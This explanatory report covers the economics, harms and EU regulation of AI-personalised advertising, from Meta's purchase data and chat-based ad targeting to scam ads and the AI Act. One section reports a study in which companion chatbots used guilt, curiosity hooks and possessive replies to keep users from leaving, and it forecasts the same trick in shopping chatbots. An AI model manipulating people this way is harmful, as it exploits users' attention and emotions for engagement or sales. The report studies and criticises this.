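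For most of each campaign's audience, Meta used the purchase reports to look for likely buyers. For a small part, it instead looked for people likely to click. In both parts, it randomly withheld the advertisements from some people so the researchers could count incremental customers.

The median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 with the purchase data and would rise to $49.93 without it. At that higher cost, $1,000 of advertising would bring in about 20 new customers instead of 26. The advertisements stayed the same, so the entire difference came from who saw them.

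If Meta's new text tool increased incremental customers by 6.7%, as much as it increased clicks, it would cut the cost of each one by roughly $2.40, from $38.16 to $35.76. Using purchase data saves $11.77, nearly five times as much. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because the text tool was tested against an earlier AI tool, while the campaigns without purchase data could still use everything Meta knows from its own apps. The results would therefore understate the total value of both AI text and personal data.

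More data isn't always worth much more money. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* finds that websites selling advertising space gain the most from being able to recognise a user, and that a record of the user's browsing adds little.

Whether the purchase data makes advertising profitable depends on what the company earns from a customer. These are the results of spending $1,000 at the two median costs:

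| Profit per new customer | With purchase data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Loses $476 | Loses $599 |
| $45 | Gains $179 | Loses $99 |
| $200 | Gains $4,241 | Gains $3,006 |

A company that earns $20 from each customer should not run the median campaign, and one that earns $200 should run it with or without the data. The data affects the decision only for a company that earns an amount in between.

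Costs varied widely around the median. A tenth of campaigns cost less than $5.86 per incremental customer, and a tenth cost more than $241.95, which would lose money even on a mattress that earns $200. Small advertisers depended on the purchase data more than large ones. The data also brought in more customers who were still buying six months later, perhaps because the products suited them better or because they saw more advertisements in the meantime.

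Wernerfelt and colleagues estimate what happens when one advertiser loses the data while its rivals keep it. If all advertisers lost it together, bids might fall and partly offset the loss.

The cost of an incremental customer would also be a useful measure for advertisers on ChatGPT. At the price earlier in 2026, $25 per thousand views, an advertiser would match Meta's median cost if about one view in 1,500 brought in an incremental customer. The threefold return in OpenAI's example can't be converted into this cost.

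### When a gain covers its cost

For the marketplace's experiments, the benefit in the break-even rule is the extra sales per person multiplied by the profit margin. The table shows the most that each use of AI could cost per million people without losing money. Each figure covers the full length of the experiment, from one day for the notifications to two months for the chatbot.

| Use of AI | 10% margin | 25% margin | 50% margin |
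|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $27,400 | $68,500 | $137,000 |
| Search | $6,480 | $16,200 | $32,400 |
| Product descriptions | $1,040 | $2,600 | $5,200 |
| Notifications | $100 | $250 | $500 |

The notification figures use Fang and colleagues' estimate for people who actually received an AI message. At a 25% margin, each message must cost less than 0.025 cents for the company to profit. If software can write each message for 0.01 cents, the company makes $150 per million messages. If each costs 0.1 cents, it loses $750 per million.

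Having people check every personalised message would be far too expensive. A reviewer who earns $20 an hour and spends five seconds on each message costs nearly three cents a message, more than a hundred times the limit. A company that writes one good message for everybody needs to check it only once, but personalised messages have to go out mostly unchecked or pass through a cheap automatic filter like the one Douyin uses for its titles.

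Companies with expensive products can more easily recover the cost of better advertisements. In the invented campaign with 500 incremental sales, a 6.7% improvement would add about 33 sales, worth about $670 to a company that makes $20 on each sale and $6,700 to one that makes $200. If the software and the staff to run it cost $2,000 per campaign, only the second company would profit from it. Even that company would lose money if the extra clicks produced only a quarter of the expected sales, because the gain would then be about $1,700.

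All these calculations assume that the price of advertising space stays constant. If rivals use the same tool and bid more for that space, the higher price could absorb much of the remaining profit.

### When an advertisement puts people off

People sometimes react badly to an advertisement because they think a machine made it. In the Taboola study, raters who did not know the pictures' origin judged whether AI had made them. AI pictures that they took for human work, or were unsure about, had a click-through rate of 0.79%, compared with 0.62% for those they recognised as AI. Human pictures that looked like AI did even worse, at 0.55%. The researchers did not assign these looks at random, so clumsiness may both reduce clicks and make a picture look more like AI. Large faces tended to make a picture seem human-made, while intense colours made it seem artificial.

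The Taboola tool used an image generator that is now several years old. Newer ones should make fewer obvious mistakes, but their pictures still vary in how artificial they look, according to a later presentation of *AI in disguise* by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues.

Telling people that AI made an advertisement can lose more clicks than using AI gains. The Decoder reports that a label cut clicks by 31% in the study where entirely AI-made advertisements had gained 19% more clicks. If both effects applied to the same advertisement, it would get about 18% fewer clicks than the human-made version. The wording of the label may matter, since *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (2026) suggests that people can respond better when the advertiser explains clearly what AI contributed.

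Personalisation can also put people off. Research by Wayne Hoyer of the University of Texas found that people become less willing to buy when personalised marketing feels creepy, according to *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers* from the McCombs School of Business. If Ana gets a mattress advertisement that mentions her divorce, she may wonder how the company knows about it instead of considering the mattress.

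Emotional messages are a particular risk. The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) describes Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee's conclusions about why people welcome some AI advertisements and resent others. People can feel tricked when a company uses AI to stir an emotion, such as by generating a picture of a hungry child. Magee explains that they react quickly to the picture, then reflect that a machine is claiming to have feelings it doesn't have.

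Choi and Magee think people accept AI more readily when they can see why the campaign needed it. In 2023 Coca-Cola invited people to make their own art with its logo, which would have been nearly impossible without AI, and many enjoyed it. But viewers mocked the company's AI-made Christmas commercial in 2025.

Emotional tailoring fits both descriptions. Only software could write a separate message to each of a million people, so the company has an obvious reason to use it. But if the message tells Ana that somebody understands how lonely her evenings are, she may resent it all the more when she realises that nobody does. Magee expects people to get used to AI in advertising, as they did to computer-generated effects in films, so the penalty may shrink.

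Some of the damage could take months to appear in sales. Colleen Kirk and Julian Givi asked people to imagine receiving a heartfelt message from a salesperson who had sold them a set of weights. Those who learned that AI had written it said they would be less likely to recommend the shop and more likely to switch brands next time, according to Innovate LI's *Study: Consumers authentically annoyed by AI content*. What people say about an imaginary shop is weak evidence of what they would do. But a shop running a one-day test of notifications would see the extra clicks and not any customers it lost this way, because they wouldn't go elsewhere until they next needed something.

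## Who is harmed and how

When an AI-generated emotional message annoys a customer, the company eventually loses sales. Other harms affect only the person who sees the advertisement, so the company can ignore them and still make money.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others. Fraudsters have used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to take people's money, and Meta has estimated how much it earns from those advertisements. There is decent evidence that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt worthless, but much less that an advertiser used this to sell them something. Some of the worst harms people fear from chatbots are still only predictions.

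### What ordinary questions give away

On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. More than a billion people a month were using its chatbot, Meta AI, when the company announced the change. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. The change covers typed and spoken conversations on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Meta's Ray-Ban Display smart glasses (Roytburg, 2025).

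Facebook's revised privacy policy lets it collect people's questions to Meta AI, the chatbot's replies, the actions people request and their feedback, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). The policy also covers what people tell the chatbot about others. If a friend asks Meta AI what to cook for Ana during her chemotherapy, Facebook may record something about Ana's health even if she has never used the chatbot. Instagram made the same change, and its policy no longer details the information it uses to choose advertisements, according to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

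Meta says it does not show people advertisements based on conversations about their health, religious views, sexual orientation, political views, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. This policy should stop the crudest abuses, such as an advertisement for antidepressants after a conversation about depression. But people also reveal sensitive facts in conversations about other subjects.

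Suppose Ana asks for dinner recipes without soft cheese or raw fish, and then for a good alcohol-free wine. She doesn't mention pregnancy, but many pregnant women ask the same things. In an invented population of a million women, 20,000 are pregnant. One in ten of them asks questions like these, as does one in a thousand of the others. That makes 2,000 pregnant women and 980 others, so about two-thirds of the women who ask are pregnant, compared with 2% of all women.

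If the software links such questions to buying prams, it might show Ana a pram advertisement while a colleague is looking at her screen. Meta could reduce this risk by checking what a conversation implies as well as its topic, but its announcement describes the exclusions only by topic. Nobody outside the company can tell how often its system makes such inferences.

Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025, *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*) that people who use Meta AI could not opt out of having their use of the chatbot personalise their ads. They can adjust their advertising preferences or stop using the chatbot. Conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp do not affect a person's other Meta accounts unless the person has linked them. Meta initially excluded the UK, the EU and South Korea from the change.

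Meta argues that many people already expect their activity to make what they see more relevant, and that a chat about hiking is no different from liking a page about it. That is fair for hiking, but less convincing for questions people ask a chatbot because they would be embarrassed to ask anyone else. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* had warned in 2024 that chat logs hold a great deal of personal information that advertisers would find valuable, including questions about health. After Meta's announcement, 36 civil society groups asked the FTC to suspend the programme, according to Naidu's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (2026).

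In June 2026 Meta said it would use what people do on other companies' websites and apps to personalise their feeds and its chatbot's replies, as well as their advertisements. People can turn off the personalisation, but Meta still collects the data, according to *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites to personalize its AI* (Gangwar, 2026). If Ana looks at cots in an online shop, her visit could therefore influence the chatbot's replies, and her messages to the chatbot could influence which advertisements she sees.

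In November 2026 Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The statement does not mention advertising, so it does not show whether conversations with Muse can affect the advertisements British users see.

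Whether anyone has been harmed yet depends partly on what counts as harm. If losing control of private information counts, Meta harmed a very large number of people when the change took effect. If harm requires a consequence, such as a colleague learning about a pregnancy, the new policies show only that it could happen.

### Teenagers who feel worthless

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document about young people's emotions. The document described an analysis of 6.4 million people at school, at university and in work. According to The Conversation, it claimed that the analysis could distinguish when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "stupid", "useless" or "a failure". The Drum (2017) reported that some were as young as 14 and that Facebook confirmed it had shared the research with advertisers.

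Facebook apologised, then called the article misleading a few days later, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook denies it manipulates vulnerable teens for advertising*. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company said that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the research to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

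Even if all of that is true, aggregated research could still help an advertiser reach unhappy teenagers. The analysis also found that young people express different emotions on different days of the week. To use invented numbers, if 10% of teenagers feel bad about their looks on an ordinary evening and 15% do on Sundays, a skin cream company could advertise on Sunday evenings and reach 50% more insecure teenagers, using only their age and the day of the week.

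In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, alleged at a US Senate hearing that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers (TechBriefly, 2025). According to a letter from the committee's chairman, Grassley (2025), she said that when a girl deleted a selfie, advertisers would advertise beauty products and weight-loss supplements to her.

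In her written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) said that Facebook inferred people's emotional state from posts they had written or deleted, photos, private conversations and data from brokers. She called the practice widespread throughout her years there. As evidence, she cited 2016 Facebook marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application for inferring personality traits such as emotional stability. The marketing research shows that Facebook encouraged emotional advertising, but not that it sold advertisers access to unhappy children. The patent application describes what the company thought its software might do and doesn't establish whether the company used it.

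Grassley says Meta answered the allegations by pointing to its 2017 denial. But his letter quotes messages in which Facebook executives discussed how to respond to the original article. Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, asked whether they really couldn't confirm that the company did not target people based on insecurity or how they felt. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

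The executives may have known that such targeting took place, or they may have been unable to rule out that software trained on people's behaviour had learned to respond to signs of distress. Either way, they were less sure in private than the company's public statement suggested. The statement was also narrower than it sounded, because a platform that offers no tool for targeting sad people can still show them certain advertisements more often.

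This is good evidence that Facebook studied teenagers' distress and discussed it with advertisers. The claim that advertisers then targeted individual teenagers rests mainly on Wynn-Williams's testimony. She held a senior job and would have heard a lot, but she worked on policy rather than on the advertising system. The documents include no follow-up of teenagers who saw such advertisements, so they don't show whether those teenagers felt worse or bought anything.

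### Chatbots that ask people not to leave

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and some of their makers earn money from advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when someone says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times for each app.

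At five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was going too soon or that the chatbot would suffer alone. Others hinted at something interesting to come or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies.

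The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary farewell or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

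| Reply to "goodbye" | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

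The promise of one more thing made people curious enough to stay, and several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Neither did guilt, even when the chatbot pleaded, perhaps because people feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. In a review of 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, often politely.

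Based on the last column, the curiosity tactic looks the most worrying. Hinting at something more kept people longest and did not clearly increase their wish to quit, so competition would do little to remove it. Pleading and grabbing also held people for a while, but made them much more likely to want to quit, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid both.

The measured harm is small. An extra 82 seconds hardly matters to someone who says goodbye once. For a lonely person who says it ten times a day, it would add up to nearly 14 minutes if the trick kept working, though people may learn to ignore it. The curiosity tactic worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but the researchers did not test relationships that had lasted for months, where guilt might be much more effective.

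The companies may not have intended their apps to behave this way. Several of the apps let people chat with a range of characters, some created by other users, and a possessive character may be possessive because someone wanted it to be. But Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid the problem.

None of these replies tried to sell anything, but PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, so longer conversations could earn them more money. A shopping chatbot could use the same trick to sell directly. When Ana says she'll think about it, the chatbot might reply that there is one thing she should know about the mattress first. This is a forecast, but a company would need to add only one line to the chatbot's instructions to make it reply this way.

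### Advertisements for scams

The evidence of financial harm is much stronger. A November 2025 Reuters investigation, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on internal Meta documents. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta estimated that advertisements with clear signs of fraud were shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year.

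Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. That figure probably includes many scams that didn't start with an advertisement. A former Canadian army officer, for example, lost C$40,000 to a cryptocurrency scam after a hacker took over a friend's Facebook account.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it included many legitimate advertisements and that the true figure was lower, but declined to give that figure. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Even half the estimated revenue would be about $8 billion a year.

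Personalisation makes the problem worse for people who respond. According to the documents, someone who clicks on a scam advertisement is likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. This can happen even to someone who clicked out of suspicion, since the software can't easily distinguish suspicion from enthusiasm.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an ad auction, aiming to price them out. Stone said tests of this approach had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But the people who most need protection may benefit least from the higher prices.

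In an invented example, a scammer will pay $200 for each victim, and an honest advertisement is worth 0.5 cents per showing. The platform penalises the scammer by counting only half of its bid.

| Who sees it | Chance of falling for the scam | Value of the scam's bid | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 1 in 25,000 | 0.8 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Trusting person | 1 in 2,500 | 8 cents | 4 cents |

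Without the penalty, the scam beats the honest advertisement for both people. With it, the cautious person sees the honest advertisement, but the trusting person still sees the scam. If most people are cautious, the number of scam advertisements falls sharply, so the platform can truthfully report progress. The overall fall in reports that Stone described can't show whether the most trusting users benefited.

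The amount of fraud also depends on how hard Meta tries to stop it. In 2024 Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

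Meta's internal goal was to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 6% by the end of 2026. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. Some of the advertisements used AI to impersonate public figures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026).

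Fraud is older than personalised advertising, so the question is how much personal data adds to it. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) describes a study which found that fraud complaints to American authorities fell substantially after Apple let iPhone users tell apps not to track them. This suggests that tracking helps criminals, though perhaps because they steal or buy the data rather than because they use it to target advertisements.

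### Higher prices and worse sellers

People can also lose money to companies that break no rules. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) compared the products in people's targeted advertisements with those they could have found by searching. Participants visited a random selection from 129 websites on their own computers and sent in links from the advertisements they saw. The researchers then searched for competing products. About a week later, participants rated products from their own advertisements, products from the search results and random products.

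The researchers ran the experiment twice, a year apart, with nearly 500 people each time. Li Jiang's *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"* reports that advertised products cost 8.5% more on average than comparable products from search the first time and 25% more the second time. At those rates, a mattress that costs $800 through search would cost $868 or $1,000 through an advertisement. Sellers with the lowest quality rating, F, were also more common among the advertisements. In the first experiment, even identical products cost more in advertisements, so better quality can't explain the whole difference.

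Participants found the products in their advertisements more relevant than random products. In the second experiment, this was because they had already searched for those products. An advertisement for a mattress that Ana looked at last week is relevant, but it doesn't save her much searching.

Personalisation may not have caused the higher prices. Companies with high margins can afford more advertising, so their products may appear in advertisements more often. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2024) suggests an explanation from a 1980 model by the economist Hal Varian, in which high prices can survive because some customers compare prices and others don't. The paper also cautions that its results, which come from display advertisements in the Chrome browser, may not apply to phones, social media or Amazon.

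A higher price can also be worth paying. If finding the $800 mattress would take Ana three hours, she may reasonably prefer to pay $868 for the one in front of her, but she can make that choice sensibly only if she knows the cheaper one exists. An advertisement may also be a small seller's only chance of reaching her, because large companies dominate search results.

The participants didn't have to buy anything, so the experiments measured bad offers rather than actual losses. Moradi and colleagues describe a field experiment that comes closer to measuring losses. People who installed software to block advertisements regretted fewer of their purchases, and people who removed it were less satisfied with theirs. The software blocked all kinds of advertisements, so the experiment can't show how much of the regret was due to tailoring. By contrast, the online marketplace that tested AI messages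 and descriptions saw no increase in returns, perhaps because it was helping people choose among products on its own site, while ordinary web advertisements come from anyone who pays.

### Children, politics and trust

Children who see more advertising are more likely to use tobacco, alcohol and drugs, according to research that Moradi and colleagues cite. But this is a correlation, and children who see more of it may differ in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them. The research also concerns advertising in general, so it is of little help in judging whether personalisation adds to the risk.

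Limiting personalised advertising aimed at children can also reduce the number of videos made for them. After the FTC made YouTube stop tracking viewers of children's videos, channels that made these videos posted fewer of them. Among channels that had published both children's and other videos, 42% stopped making children's videos. How much children lost depends on how good the missing videos would have been. Moradi and colleagues suspect that some markets for children's content are full of poor material that exists mainly because it is easy to fill with advertisements.

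In politics, the evidence gives less reason to worry about personal data than about AI. In the large British experiment with chatbots, personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect, much less than training a model to persuade. A campaign that wanted to mislead voters would therefore gain more from a persuasive chatbot that knew nothing about them than from a detailed profile. A change of one point could still decide a close election if only one side achieved it, but rival campaigns can buy the same tools.

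Labelled advertisements inside a chatbot's answers lowered trust in one small experiment, but nobody has yet shown that advertising has damaged trust in chatbots generally. It is plausible, though still a forecast, that people will come to suspect all chatbots because advertisers pay to influence some of them, and will then also ignore good advice, such as a warning about a scam.

### How small effects can do serious harm

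In most experiments, tailoring changes the average person's behaviour only slightly. But a few people may account for nearly all of that change, so the harm to them could be more than slight.

Suppose a lender advertises an expensive loan to a million people, of whom 10,000 are short of money. The lender can use a general advertisement or one written for people panicking about the rent. The other 990,000 people respond equally to both, but the second advertisement works much better on the 10,000.

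| | People who see it | Borrow after the general advertisement | Borrow after the tailored one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of money | 10,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 495 | 495 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 695 | 995 |

Tailoring leads only three more people in 10,000 to borrow, or 300 in an audience of one million. If each of them ends up $1,500 worse off after interest, late fees and bank charges, they lose $450,000 between them. That averages 45 cents for each person who saw the advertisement, but the whole loss falls on the 300 extra borrowers, at a time when they can't pay the rent.

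A typical study would miss this harm. A survey of 2,000 people would include about 20 who were short of money, and tailoring would lead, on average, fewer than one of them to take the loan. The median person's loss would be zero.

If software tests both advertisements and keeps the one that produces more loans, it will keep the second. It may also learn to show that advertisement mostly to people in trouble, who are far more likely to borrow. The lender then spends less on advertising for each loan, so it can afford to look for more people in trouble.

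Some real evidence is consistent with this. The marketplace's AI tools had the largest effects on people who had recently bought little from it, and in the bookselling experiment most people did not notice that a chatbot was steering them. Neither finding proves that the people who respond most also lose most.

Benefits can be just as uneven. If the advertisement had offered a cheap loan to people already paying for an expensive one, 300 of them might each have saved $1,500. The lender's software would have recorded the same 300 extra loans. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to follow the borrowers who were already in trouble and check after a year whether they had more or less money.

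## What the law forbids and whether consent and labels protect people

A company that seeks out and sells to people in trouble does not break the law merely because some of them end up worse off. Under European Union (EU) law, whether it does depends partly on whether the company exploited their situation. Under American law, it depends mostly on whether the company misled them or caused harm they couldn't reasonably avoid.

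Suppose Ana tells an AI assistant that her evenings have been empty since the divorce and both her credit cards are at their limit. The software infers that she is lonely and in debt. "You shouldn't have to get through this alone," it says in a warm voice, and offers an upgraded companion that will call her every night for €60 a month. Ana signs up for the minimum term of one year, which commits her to €720. The company doesn't label the message as a promotion. In its tests, 2% of people like Ana subscribed after a plain description of the service and 6% after the sympathetic message.

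### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, and two of the bans could apply to personalised emotional advertising. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties followed on 2 August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

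| What a regulator must show | Ban on manipulation | Ban on exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on judgement | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | No separate requirement |
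| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets the bans, but they don't bind courts. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the guidelines' example of a subliminal technique is an image that flashes by too quickly for a viewer to notice. Ana hears every word, so to apply the ban, a regulator would have to classify the message as manipulative or deceptive instead.

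A warm tone isn't enough for that. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law, and the guidelines say the same about AI that fits advertisements to people's preferences. The legal researcher Théo Antunes takes a stricter approach, described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. He reserves the word "persuasion" for logical reasoning, which would make almost every emotional advertisement suspect. The company's main problem is that it presented a sales pitch as concern for Ana, which looks deceptive.

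The company's own tests would help to prove that the message changed people's decisions. If the message put nobody off, about two-thirds of those who subscribed after hearing it would not have subscribed after hearing the plain description. The regulator couldn't tell whether Ana was one of them, but the ban on manipulation also protects groups. The regulator also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because both bans cover a system that has this effect.

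The harm is harder to prove. Financial loss counts, and the guidelines tell regulators to consider how vulnerable the person is and whether the damage can be undone. For someone who can't pay her rent, €720 could be significant. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money, but the case would be much weaker if the trick cost each customer €3.

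The ban on exploiting vulnerability fits Ana's case better because it doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique. It probably covers her debt, as an economic situation. It probably doesn't cover her loneliness, because the guidelines say that anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it may still fall under the ban on manipulation. The guidelines list, as an example of a forbidden practice, an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in dire financial trouble. The seller of a costly companion finds customers in much the same way, although the product isn't a predatory loan.

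### Reading emotions and disclosing AI

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but most advertising reaches people elsewhere. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, so it doesn't apply to moods inferred from the content of a message. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use AI to track its employees' emotions from their voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking customers' emotions on the same calls.

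If the assistant does infer Ana's mood from her voice, the company running it must tell her. She must also be told that she is talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Both duties apply from 2 August 2026. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online services to make advertising recognisable as advertising and to identify the company behind it. None of these rules would require anyone to tell Ana that the software had inferred she was in debt.

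### Sensitive data and minors

The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from choosing advertisements through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans advertisements based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

The EU's list of sensitive data covers depression, because it concerns health, but not debt or loneliness. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even when it reveals something on the list only indirectly. If the assistant had inferred that Ana was depressed, that inference would probably count too, even if she never used the word.

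A larger gap is that these rules probably don't cover private conversations with a stand-alone assistant, because they apply to platforms that publish users' content, such as Instagram.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to both. The company needs a legal basis for using Ana's conversations to sell to her, which for this kind of advertising usually means her consent. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, explains that people must give consent freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Even with consent, companies can't collect whatever they like. The EU's highest court has ruled that Meta may not use people's data for advertising without limits on what type of data it uses, how much, or for how long.

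### An older law against unfair selling

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is probably the law that best fits Ana's case. It bans aggressive selling, and one of the signs it lists is that the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the buyer's judgement. A regulator would need to show that undue influence significantly impaired Ana's freedom of choice and was likely to lead her to buy something she otherwise wouldn't have, but it wouldn't need to prove significant harm. The company may also have broken the directive's rules on misleading omissions by hiding that it was selling.

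The company could reply that its software detected Ana's misfortune and no employee knew about it. That defence is weak if its staff designed and tested a message for people who are lonely and in debt. It would be much stronger if a model trained only to win subscriptions had arrived at the message without their direction.

EU law also gives Ana 14 days to withdraw from most contracts she makes online, though she may have to pay for the days she used. That could help her more than any of the bans, because she wouldn't have to prove anything.

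On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries over the existing rules and adds new ones for digital selling. It isn't law yet. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

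Some of the proposal would help Ana. The limits on profiling minors and using sensitive data would extend to companies that don't run a platform, including the maker of a private assistant. All companies dealing with consumers online would have to avoid interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some widespread violations. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that circumstances can make people vulnerable, as can age or disability. They leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough when AI agents are involved.

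According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option that the Commission's impact assessment preferred included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on personalised advertising leaves this ban out. Without it, regulators would have to rely on the rules about aggressive selling and argue each case separately. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), criticises the proposal more broadly for leaving consumers unprotected from online tracking and the trade in their data.

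The proposal also doesn't require companies to collect extra data to find out whether someone is a minor. That protects privacy, but a company that avoids learning its customers' ages faces less risk under the ban.

### Meta's less personalised advertisements

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest platforms, Meta needs a person's consent to combine their data from different services for advertising. If the person refuses, Meta must offer them a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service.

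In November 2023 Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting personalised advertisements and paying a monthly subscription to see no advertisements. The European Commission decided in April 2025 that this broke the law because Meta offered no equivalent option that used less data, and fined the company €200 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta earned about that much from advertising every eight hours. Meta appealed, calling the decision "both incorrect and unlawful", according to Belga News Agency's *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices*. Meta argues that a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court supports the subscription model.

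Meta had already added a free option with less personalised advertisements in November 2024. People could reach it only after choosing advertisements over a subscription, and a screen on the way told them they were "all set". BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never went past that screen.

In December 2025 the European Commission announced that Meta would offer users an "effective choice" from January 2026 (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). In its compliance report of 6 March, Meta (2026) said that everyone who chooses ads must now choose between personalised and less personalised ones, and that users could not dismiss the choice screens from March. Meta maintains that the less personalised option already went far beyond what the law requires.

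BEUC welcomed the removal of the "all set" screen but found that most of the old problems remain. The less personalised option still appears only at the second stage. People who choose it get advertising breaks that interrupt their browsing, and BEUC argues that having less data doesn't make these breaks necessary. It also believes Meta is likely to preselect personalised advertisements for most people, based on the earlier screens. The *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026) called on Meta to put all three options on the first screen, with nothing preselected and no breaks.

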